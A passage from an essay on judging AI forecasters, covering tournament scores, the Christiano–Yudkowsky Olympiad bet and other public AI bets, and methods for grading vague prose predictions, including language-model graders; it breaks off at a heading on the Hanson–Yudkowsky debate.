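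Metaculus also publishes a second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and then pushes the result towards the extremes. This more confident version did better on the yes-or-no questions, with a Brier score of 0.182. It did slightly worse on questions about quantities and dates, with a CRPS of 0.103, and the gap was clearer under the log score. One of the analysts explained that the crowd was already overconfident on the worst-scoring of these questions, so the adjustment magnified its errors.

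### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose estimates of long-run danger, including human extinction, deserved more trust. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the scores support neither those who fear AI nor those who dismiss the danger. The questions were also a weak test of skill at forecasting AI, because most of the 38 were about other subjects.

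The survey of 2025 outcomes gave a similar result. On its benchmark questions, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and those who expected this later scored +0.059, where higher is better. The difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI suggests one reason why people with such different views can be similarly accurate. They may agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores imply. Some forecasters expect AGI to take decades because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things.

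In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She did not think faster progress on her ten tasks should mechanically raise that number, because she had chosen them partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

A little evidence about much longer forecasts comes from politics. Some of Tetlock's experts had answered questions in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away, and Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers once the period ended in 2022. One question was which countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage.

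If the same were true of AI, the domain experts' better short-run forecasts would be a reason to give more weight to their long-run ones. But Tetlock and colleagues warn that their samples were small, their probability scale was flawed and their forecasters were rushed. They also chose quantities that change slowly and have known causes, neither of which is true of AI.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The experts will gain another 3.2 bits on the superforecasters if he has, and the superforecasters will gain 0.12 bits on the experts if he hasn't.

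## Bets between forecasters who disagree

Two forecasters who have never entered the same tournament can still test their forecasts against each other with a bet. Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the Olympiad is the best documented one about AI, although they staked credibility rather than money.

### The terms and the result

In their November 2021 exchange, Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for predictions because he expected that otherwise both would claim later events as support for their own views. Christiano first gave an AI about a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2024, and less than 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%" in a quick reply to a reader who had told him that Metaculus users gave about 8%. Christiano then looked through ten years of Olympiad papers, found that solving four of the six problems earned gold more often than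 he had remembered, and raised his own figure to 8%.

The final version of the bet, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, covered the contests of 2022 to 2025 and any AI built before the contest it entered. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in a contest, usually problem 6 under a rule he wrote. Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would raise them less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem. A silver or bronze medal would not change his probabilities and would earn Yudkowsky nothing.

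In July 2025 the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved every problem except problem 6 and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Manifold's play-money prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and Christiano did.

Yudkowsky therefore won on the gold medal, while Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem proved correct for the whole period. Christiano could have gained very little from this, even if Yudkowsky had taken the other side. If Yudkowsky had given the hardest problem 8% to Christiano's 4%, Christiano would have gained 0.06 bits.

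### Why one bit doubles a forecaster's weight

Under the log score, the credit at stake was

log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky if an AI won gold, and
log₂(92/84) = 0.13 bits to Christiano if none did.

Christiano would have needed to win nearly eight such bets to gain as much as Yudkowsky did from one medal. The terms were still fair to both, because the break-even chance of a medal was 11.6%, and Yudkowsky believed the true chance was higher while Christiano believed it was lower.

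Christiano derived the doubling of Yudkowsky's weight from a "mixture of experts", a weighted average of several people's forecasts. An observer who trusts the two men equally starts with a weight of one half on each and a combined forecast of 12%. After a gold medal, the observer multiplies each weight by the probability that forecaster gave the medal. Yudkowsky's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 and Christiano's becomes 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, or two thirds and one third when rescaled to add up to 1. Without a medal, Yudkowsky's weight would have fallen to 47.7% and Christiano's risen to 52.3%.

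Betting produces the same numbers if the two men stake credibility as a Kelly bettor stakes money, choosing the amount that makes the bank grow fastest in the long run. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 credits and the price is the combined forecast of 12%. Under Kelly's formula, Yudkowsky stakes 45 credits, or (0.16 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12) of his bank, and Christiano stakes 333, or (0.12 − 0.08)/0.12 of his. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 credits and Christiano with 667, a ratio of 2 to 1. If none does, Christiano ends with 1,045 and Yudkowsky with 955, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.

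Yudkowsky had written "at least 16%", and Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if he won. Christiano advised him to state a higher number beforehand, so that Christiano would get correspondingly more credit if no AI won. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

| Yudkowsky's stated chance | Yudkowsky's credit after a gold medal | Christiano's credit after none |
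|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.00 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 30% | 1.91 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 50% | 2.64 bits | 0.88 bits |

Admirers who now give Yudkowsky more than one bit of credit for the Olympiad are scoring him on a row of this table that he declined to choose.

### Why observers might move much less

The sums show how much better one forecast was than another, but observers want to know whose view of AI to trust. The commenter who thought doubling the weights was far too strong would have shifted them by a factor of only about 1.05 after a gold medal and 1.005 after none, and would have shifted them more for a medal in 2022 than for one in 2025.

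Such a small shift is consistent with Bayes' theorem if the two men's forecasts only weakly reflect what their theories imply. Suppose an observer thinks that Yudkowsky's general view of AI, carefully worked out, implies a 12.3% chance of gold, and that Christiano's implies 11.7%. The ratio is then 1.05 in Yudkowsky's favor after a gold and 1.007 in Christiano's favor after none. The rest of the gap between their forecasts of 16% and 8% would reflect how each man happened to guess about a field in which neither worked.

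Christiano largely accepted this. He replied that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and that observers already had other evidence about both of them, which was not independent of the bet. He moved the claim about doubling into a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as a prescription. His post had already listed ways the question missed their real dispute. The question hardly tested whether trends can be extrapolated, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend. It also didn't test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

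Readers had moved further in response to argument alone. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that the Metaculus forecast for Christiano's prediction about the doubling of world output fell by about four points, to 69%, after the 2021 debate. That drop multiplies the odds against the prediction by about 1.2.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano expected a gold medal. Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance, so a forecast of 50% would have outscored his by 1.6 bits. One commenter posted 30%, could offer no reason beyond intuition, and beat him by 0.9 bits. Yudkowsky and Christiano still did better than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave 2.3%. The medal is evidence that Yudkowsky was less surprised than Christiano, which is a weaker claim than saying he foresaw it.

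Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal also revealed little about what AI could do. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 means "brutal". The systems solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25 and missed the one rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below. Google's systems had already solved harder problems, including one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. Epoch AI was impressed mainly by the systems' reliability, since they had a single attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

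Yudkowsky might therefore not have won his bit if the paper had been harder. Christiano had worried about this in 2022, when he wrote that an AI with four attempts would probably get one easy paper. But Epoch AI compared the result with what people knew a few weeks earlier, while the bet was about what they expected in 2022. By mid-2025 it was no longer surprising that an AI could solve medium-difficulty Olympiad problems, which is itself a reason to think 8% had been too low.

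### Bets with money on them

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, announced a bet at odds of 10 to 1 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

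Readers can infer less about their beliefs from the odds than they could from two stated probabilities. Brundage gains on average only if the chance of success is above 91%, so he was evidently very confident. Marcus gains on average if it is below 91%, so he could have taken the bet while thinking that Brundage would probably win. They warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They have also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the bet decides only the choice of charity.

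Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human help. Brundage can't reach eight tasks without at least one of these. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave him a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, he needed odds of nearly 5 to 1 in his favour to break even, but he offered 10 to 1 against himself.

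The bet is still open. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote in September that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The agreed judges have wide discretion and may well count more tasks than Marcus does. They can also count a task that no system has attempted, if they think an AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

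A bet by the economist Bryan Caplan went wrong for him much faster. In January 2023, after ChatGPT scored a D on his labour economics midterm, he wagered $500 in *AI Bet!* that no AI would get an A on five of his six latest midterms by January 2029. He reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, took the other side and paid his stake in advance.

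Three months later, GPT-4 took the test that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-best mark in the class. Caplan admitted in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that base rates had "clearly failed" him, since he had expected a C that year and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. He did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. To rule out that GPT-4 had seen the answers, he gave it an exam from a course he had never taught before, and he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the highest mark in the class. The bet remains formally open, but Caplan recognised his error within months, nearly six years before the deadline.

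Less than a year before he bet on rapid progress, Barnett had bet against it. In April 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu publicly offered a bet in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, and at least two people accepted. The bet depended on a list of milestones, which ranged from benchmark scores and Olympiad gold to a robot that could wash dishes and put them away. The pair lost the bet, which according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* they would have won if no more than one milestone had been reached by the end of 2025.

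*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet in which one party staked $5,000 against $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. The terms defined a crash as at least two of three revenue figures falling below set levels, which included $1.6 billion a year for OpenAI and $400 million for Anthropic. A commenter on the post has pointed out that both companies passed those levels so easily that the criteria can no longer be met. The person who bet on a crash has almost certainly lost, but because the terms tested only revenue, a forecaster could be right about a bubble and still lose if investment collapsed while sales held up.

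### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect winnings afterwards, so the optimist has to pay first, while the pessimist can still spend the money. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Under the terms, the world counts as not having ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

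The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky is also a loan, so Yudkowsky could accept it without putting the chance of doom by 2030 above 50%, as a simple bet at even odds would require. If the world survives, Caplan doubles his money in 13 years, which is a good return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could earn 3% above inflation by investing the $100, it would grow to $147, and he would come out ahead on average with any probability of doom above about 27%. If he could earn 5.5%, he would profit at any probability above zero. But to benefit from the money before the world ends, he has to spend some of it, and then he needs other savings to repay Caplan.

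Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn, who is also very worried about AI, later took the same kind of bet. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. He then accepted a larger bet with an earlier deadline, the end of 2027, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom, while the other bettor guessed the risk of extinction was one in ten million a year.

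These bets show that the pessimists are sincere, because they will owe real money if they are wrong. But the bets can't improve a pessimist's reputation. Yudkowsky will publicly lose his bet with Caplan if humanity survives to 2030, and if he wins, nobody will be alive to credit him.

### Why people rarely bet

The first difficulty is finding terms for a bet. Yudkowsky proposed several outcomes that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and $10 trillion being spent on training one model. Christiano didn't expect the first, and expected the second only after the dangerous period had passed. He was willing to bet that the world economy would double over a four-year period before the world ended, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win until just before everyone died. The two also looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky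 thought very unlikely, so that he too could risk a large loss, but found nothing suitable that would resolve in time.

Even a carefully worded bet can go wrong. Readers warned Christiano that his "hardest problem" might be an inequality that a computer could solve mechanically, and he agreed that his definition was poor. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* records that traders are so used to such accidents that they have a slang word for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses on a technicality. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan avoided one kind of argument by making himself the judge, which works only between people who trust each other. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that AI has had certain dramatic effects by the end of 2044.

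A second difficulty is adverse selection: the people keenest to accept a bet are those who know something the proposer doesn't. Suppose you think an event has a 60% chance and offer to bet on it at even odds. Half the people who see the offer know nothing and always accept. The other half know the answer and accept only when the event won't happen. Among accepted bets, the event happens 43% of the time, so you lose on average even though your 60% was right. The problem is worse for bets about AI because staff at the leading companies know results months before outsiders do. Christiano said in the 2021 exchange that he was trying to ignore what he knew of laboratories' plans, and added that Yudkowsky had no particular reason to trust him to do so.

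Long bets also tie up money. If someone is certain that an event won't happen within four years and pays 92 cents for a contract worth a dollar if they are right, they earn about 2% a year. Few people will bet for that return, so the market price of an unlikely event can stay too high. Early in 2022, a trader pushed Manifold's price for Olympiad gold down from 58% to 40%, called it a steal, and complained that the money would be stuck for years. Manifold's staff considered interest-free loans and side markets on what the price would be in a few months. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to replace one long bet with a series of two-year contracts.

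Losing a bet damages a forecaster's reputation more than refusing one. Christiano complained in 2021 that he kept offering numerical guesses while Yudkowsky mostly said which outcomes wouldn't surprise him, and that this was bound to make Christiano look worse in hindsight. He thought this was a large part of why people don't make such predictions. A lost bet has a date and a sum of money attached, and critics can cite it for years. A perfect record, such as the one Caplan had when Yudkowsky agreed to bet with him, may partly reflect a careful choice of bets.

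People who refuse to bet seldom face consequences. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk over his claims about AGI. In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he predicted that it would be superhuman at every digital task by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against each prediction and says that Musk answered neither offer. He complains that most journalists still report Musk's new dates without mentioning the old ones.

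## Can an argument without numbers be scored?

Many forecasters write at length about the future but never bet or enter a tournament, and readers often treat that writing as evidence of foresight. In May 2022, Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* started a dispute about whether readers should.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's remarks

Jotto999 required forecasts to be fixed in advance, unambiguous, numerical and numerous. By that standard, Yudkowsky had no meaningful track record. Jotto999 thought that Yudkowsky, like a pundit who always warns of a recession, was still taking credit in his remarks about the forecasters on Metaculus.

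In April 2022, Metaculus forecasters moved their date for a weak form of AGI about five years earlier. Yudkowsky responded by criticizing people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether the forecasters would be saner if they predicted what their own forecast would be in three years. In May the date moved earlier by about the same amount, after the announcement of Gato, a single system that could handle text and play games. Yudkowsky wrote that this news had not changed his own view. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky was claiming to be ahead of people who had published their numbers while withholding his own, which he could have entered on the same page.

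Yudkowsky replied that his April remark was an implicit prediction that the Metaculus date would move again within three years, and he claimed this as a successful advance prediction. Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. More likely, everyone would have forgotten the remark, so it could help his reputation but not hurt it.

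A commenter called artifex argued that even a clear prediction would have deserved little credit, because most Metaculus users would have made it too. The Metaculus date was so volatile that artifex gave an 80% chance that it would move at least five years closer at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years further away. Both moves happened, as the date went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September and later returned to March 2038. If everyone else gave the first event 80%, a forecaster who was certain of it would score only 0.32 bits more than they did. Observers can formally test whether a forecast drifts predictably in one direction, but a remark that it will move at some point doesn't test that.

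Yudkowsky's defenders made better arguments than he did. adamShimi argued that a person's model of the world can support qualitative claims without yielding an honest date, and that naming one anyway would be like picking one of an equation's many solutions and calling it "the" solution. Similarly, an investor can have good reason to think a share is overpriced but no idea when its price will fall. Jotto999 answered that an uncertain forecaster can simply give a wide distribution. That only partly answers adamShimi, who claimed that some distributions are too hard to work out. But his objection only justifies declining to give a date. It doesn't justify criticising someone else's date as too late while declining to forecast, because that criticism already implies that earlier dates deserve more probability.

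Daniel Kokotajlo, who had published a detailed scenario of AI progress the year before, believed his AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast. But he would not claim a better track record, because he hardly had one and expected to do worse on most other subjects. He thought Yudkowsky was making the same limited claim. He also thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus instead of to either of them. Jotto999 partly conceded, and changed the post to say that Yudkowsky had "implied", not "claimed", a great record.

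Another commenter defended Yudkowsky for not naming a date. If he named one and was right, everyone would be dead, and if he was wrong, people would use the mistake to dismiss the danger. A critic replied that Yudkowsky's name was already synonymous with predictions of doom, so vagueness only made him harder to rebut.

Critics can be inconsistent too. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, complained that Jotto999 refused to count qualitative predictions in Yudkowsky's favour but had shared Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which used equally qualitative predictions to give Yudkowsky a bad "track record". Jotto999 replied that neither set of predictions was a real track record, but that it was fair to point out the mistakes of someone who claims to have done well. A fair method still has to apply the same steps to successful predictions in prose as to failed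 ones.

### Turning a claim into a question

The first step is to turn each claim into a question with criteria for resolving it, but this can lose much of the claim's meaning. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Jotto999's post, gave the example of a 1970 prediction that future progress would come more in computers than in rockets. The prediction was clearly right, but any single criterion could miss its point. Jotto999 suggested using several questions instead, which could compare the two industries' shares of the economy, the growth in computing power with the growth in the distance rockets travel, and the number of people who own computers with the number who have flown in a rocket.

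Paul Lehner and colleagues developed a complete procedure for this in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. They used a written protocol to extract 237 predicted events from 14 political forecasting documents, including two US National Intelligence Estimates. They left out conditional forecasts but kept vague ones, in wording close to the original, because people who write such documents had told them that vague phrases carry meaning. For example, saying that Iran will end up "backing down" conveys that its leaders will accept less than they wanted, which a question about the terms of a treaty might miss.

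Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used 99 questions from 41 classified reports and made 71 of those questions precise. In an invented example similar to theirs, analysts warn of "widespread fighting", and the question is whether clashes will kill at least 100 people within a week. Anyone can resolve that question, but the analysts never gave an opinion on it. They might have thought widespread fighting likely and 100 deaths in a week unlikely.

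### Putting numbers on words

The second step is to assign a probability, or a range of probabilities, to the author's words. Sherman Kent's colleagues had disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant. Kent himself had taken it to mean about 65%, according to *Words of estimative probability*, an online chapter that shares the title of his best-known essay. In Kent's essay, a briefing officer reports that an airfield exists, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that the enemy may possibly extend it. The first statement is a fact, and the other two are judgements of very different strength. Kent wanted "almost certain" to mean about 93%, give or take six points, and "probable" to mean about 75%, give or take twelve.

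Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. But Lehner and colleagues cite research in which people's readings of even a common word like "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%.

Suppose a sceptic writes that event X is "very unlikely", and a rival gives it 50%. The table shows how much credit each gains over the other under three readings of "very unlikely".

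| Reading of "very unlikely" | Rival's gain if X happens | Sceptic's gain if X doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.6 bits (25 to 1) | 0.97 bits |
| 10% | 2.3 bits (5 to 1) | 0.85 bits |
| 20% | 1.3 bits (2.5 to 1) | 0.68 bits |

The choice of reading affects the score far more when the sceptic is wrong. A sceptic who can choose afterwards will claim to have meant 20% if X happened and 2% if it didn't, and so risks losing only 1.3 bits for a possible gain of 0.97. Lehner and colleagues expected forecasters to do this without noticing, because people tend to remember a "fair chance" as having meant a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't.

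An observer who thinks the three readings equally plausible should average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The average is 10.7%, which gives the rival 2.2 bits if X happens. Averaging the three bit scores instead would give 2.8 bits and overstate the evidence. The full range, from 1.3 to 4.6 bits, is also worth reporting, because someone who admires the sceptic and someone who doesn't may disagree only about the meaning of "very".

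Some statements specify only part of a probability distribution. In 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median date for AGI "well before 2050". This implies that he thought AGI was more than 50% likely to arrive by 2050, but not how much more. If it does arrive by then, he would gain between zero and one bit over a rival whose median is exactly 2050. Bensinger treated such statements similarly, as grounds for a small change of opinion.

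### Asking which view was more surprised

Often an author said nothing about the event that people later want to discuss. In that case, the third step is for an observer to estimate how likely the event was on each author's general view and take the likelihood ratio. People who say that one side "came off better" in an old argument, such as the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, are usually making this comparison informally.

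The comparison is of little use unless the observer lists all the possible outcomes and makes each view's probabilities add up to 100%. Otherwise, the view that rules nothing out appears to do best. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one author's supporters say that none of them would have surprised the author. Four outcomes can't all have been likely, and if the view doesn't favour any of them, each gets 25%. A rival view that gave 60% to what happened then scores 1.3 bits higher.

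If an event was equally likely under both views, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither view deserves credit for it. This is why Christiano pressed Yudkowsky in 2021 for predictions on which they differed.

Zack Davis thought parts of the 2008 debate could be judged this way, but he also gave the main reason to distrust the test. In a comment on Jotto999's post, he wrote that explaining why your view was "less surprised" by events is hardly more difficult than rationalising the view in the first place. Christiano concluded from an argument in the same thread that such discussions are useful only if people make actual predictions. Observers can reduce this problem by having supporters of each view write down probabilities for both views before anyone knows the outcome. If the outcome is already known, they can at least ask people who haven't heard it. The result still measures how observers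 understand a theory, which may differ from how its author understands it.

### Readers and raters

The fourth step is to use several graders and report how far they agree, which shows how much the grades depend on individual judgement. Lehner and colleagues had one group read each document and write down the probability it implied, regardless of their own beliefs. A separate group saw only the list of events, rewritten in the past tense, and judged whether each had happened. This second group didn't know what the document had predicted, so they couldn't favour or punish its authors.

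The readers agreed fairly well. On the 201 events for which all three main readers gave a number, the correlation between them was 0.70. But one reader's average was 71% and another's was 62%, so their grades would have differed even if they had ranked the events identically. Some sentences were hard to interpret. Three readers of a statement that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish refuge in Iraq inferred probabilities of 70%, 50% and 30% that it would do so, and the two raters then disagreed about whether it had.

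When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. If they had guessed, each saying "yes" as often as the events appeared to have happened, they would have agreed about 53% of the time. Lehner and colleagues calculated that 79% agreement implies each rater was right about 88% of the time.

Errors of that size hurt confident authors most. Suppose an author writes "certainly", means 99%, and is right 99% of the time. If a single rater judges each event and is wrong 12% of the time, only 87% of the author's predictions will appear correct, and the author will look badly overconfident. An equally well calibrated author who says 60% will appear right 58% of the time, a difference few readers would notice. Requiring two raters to agree removes most of this bias, since two independent raters who agree will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

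Readers disagreed more about the classified reports. At least two readers gave probabilities for 83 of Stastny and Lehner's questions, and on 22 of those the probabilities differed by 50 points or more. Stastny and Lehner also found that an internal prediction market was more accurate than the readers' interpretations of the reports. The market's average error was 30 points, compared with 42 for the readers.

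In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) argued that this comparison measured the readers more than the reports. The readers had made their own forecasts before reading each report, and these correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they then attributed to it. Some correlation would appear even if they had read perfectly, because informed people tend to agree. But across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts also correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports. Their own forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, about as good as the market's 0.188 and clearly better than the 0.252 for the forecasts they attributed to the reports.

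If Mandel is right, a skilled reader makes an author look skilled. The same could happen when readers score old arguments about AI, since almost every qualified reader already has a view. Mandel suggests that authors use a fixed vocabulary with agreed numbers, so that scoring doesn't depend on readers' judgement. The US intelligence directive he cites defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%. The midpoint of that range, 12.5%, would give the rival in the earlier example exactly 2 bits if X happened. Nobody can impose such a vocabulary on a blog post from 2008, so graders of old texts could ask one group what the phrases mean out of context and another group what happened.

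### Hindsight, selection and double counting

Even with blind raters, hindsight can affect the readers, who may interpret a phrase as a stronger forecast if they know the event occurred. Lehner and colleagues checked for this by comparing 11 documents read years after the events with three read beforehand. The forecasts in the first group looked no more accurate, which is mildly reassuring. But the groups contained different documents about different years, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest bias.

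The choice of items can distort a score even when every grade is correct. People who write short political reports leave out what is obvious and describe what they expect to happen, so 61% of the forecasts that Lehner and colleagues could score had inferred probabilities between 70% and 90%. The average error was 36 points, not much better than the 50 points from always saying 50%. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only 75% forecasts would have an average error of 37.5 points. Lehner and colleagues therefore relied on calibration, and the average calibration gap was a respectable 11 points.

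Calibration was worse in the later study. Of the 24 events to which the classified reports seemed to give about a 70% chance, only a third happened, and of the 22 at about 50%, only two did. The average error was nearly the same on the 28 questions that kept the reports' vague wording as on the 71 precise ones, so the problem probably wasn't that precise criteria made the events rarer than the reports' writers intended. Stastny and Lehner had no firm explanation but suspected that the questions were unusually hard.

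The Iraq estimate, one of the 14 documents in the earlier study, shows double counting most clearly. One sentence in it said that Syria was sheltering Iraqi Baathists and doing too little to stop foreign fighters. The protocol split this sentence into two events, and each of the three readers gave both events the same probability, with an average of 85%. Against a rival who said 50%, the estimate gains 0.77 bits for each event that happened, or 1.5 bits for both. If the second claim had to be true whenever the first was, the correct total is 0.77 bits. Someone who lists ten successes from an old debate may likewise be counting one good idea ten times.

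### Right for the wrong reason

A forecaster can also reach the right conclusion through a mistaken argument. Yudkowsky's remarks about Metaculus implied that its forecasters were slow to notice how quickly AI was improving. David Johnston, a Metaculus forecaster, gave a different explanation in the comments on Jotto999's post. He had doubted that anyone would bother to build a single system that handled both text and games, even once it was possible. Gato handled both, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Kokotajlo still thought Metaculus should have moved earlier, because Gato combined components that researchers had already published. Yudkowsky was right about which way the date would move, but at least one forecaster moved it for a reason his criticism didn't cover.

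Graders can score the conclusion and the reason together. Suppose an author gives event X a 50% chance, made up of 45% by the route the author describes and 5% by any other. A rival gives X only 10%, made up of 2% by the author's route and 8% by any other. X then happens by another route. On the conclusion alone, the author beats the rival by 2.3 bits. On the whole prediction, the rival beats the author by 0.7 bits, because the rival gave 8% to what happened and the author gave it 5%. The first score is fair for someone who only needs to know whether X will happen, and the second is fair for someone deciding whose theory to trust. Graders need to record the routes before the outcome is known, or a critic could always find some detail the author got wrong.

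*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) automates part of this check for language models that answer questions about past events. An answer that doesn't match the actual outcome scores zero. If it matches, a second model searches the web for errors in the reasons given, such as wrong dates, names or figures. The second model is told to flag only errors it is highly confident about and to treat the outcome as its "strongest anchor". That should keep wrongly flagged errors rare, but the check will catch a wrong date more readily than a bad causal argument that reaches the right answer.

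### Language models as graders

Grading prose by hand is slow, which is one reason people judge forecasters on a few memorable quotations. Language models could in principle grade everything an author has written. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) tested this on Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, using OpenAI's o3-mini. A human evaluator had found 33 predictions in the text. The model listed 29, and the evaluator accepted 23 of them. Two of those were predictions the evaluator had missed, so the model found about 21 of the original 33.

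The model merged separate claims into one, so a single false detail could cause several true claims to be marked false. It also gave a 2030 deadline to a passage about 2024, and then graded a prediction for 2030 as though that year had already passed. The evaluator quoted three passages from which the model extracted nothing, and all three described things that AI would fail to do, such as deceive people cleverly. Three examples can't establish a pattern, but a grader that tends to miss such statements would make a cautious author look bolder than the text supports.

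The model was worse at grading than at extraction. Its grades differed from the human's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right). It had no web access, and the evaluator expected that a version with web search could cut the difference to about 0.2.

The scale can also mislead. It came from an earlier review of futurists' predictions, which multiplied correctness by a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. A wrong prediction scores zero however confidently the author made it, so this system rewards long shots. A prediction of difficulty 1 that is certain to succeed earns 2 points, while a prediction of difficulty 5 with a 25% chance of success earns 2.5 on average. The likelihood ratio also rewards difficult predictions, but it penalizes failures.

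More recent systems are much better at resolving questions that already have clear criteria. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote and resolved 1,499 questions. A person checked 100 of the rulings and found four mistakes, for an estimated error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Careful checking took 13 minutes a question, even with AI assistance, so a person would need about 325 hours to resolve the whole set.

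Two of the system's four mistakes were wrong answers. The other two were definite answers to questions it should have annulled. The sample contained three such questions, and the system annulled only one. One of its models, Gemini 3 Pro, would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, because it tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Few questions with precise criteria need annulling, but a grader working through old essays about AI would find claims with no definite answer far more often.

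## Grading the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and Yudkowsky's wider record

Several people have graded the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate over AI foom by hand, and they disagree about who won. Yudkowsky has said he came off better than Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republishes their blog posts, the transcript of their 2011 in-person debate and a later technical report by Yudkowsky, in more than 700 pages.

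### What the two men claimed

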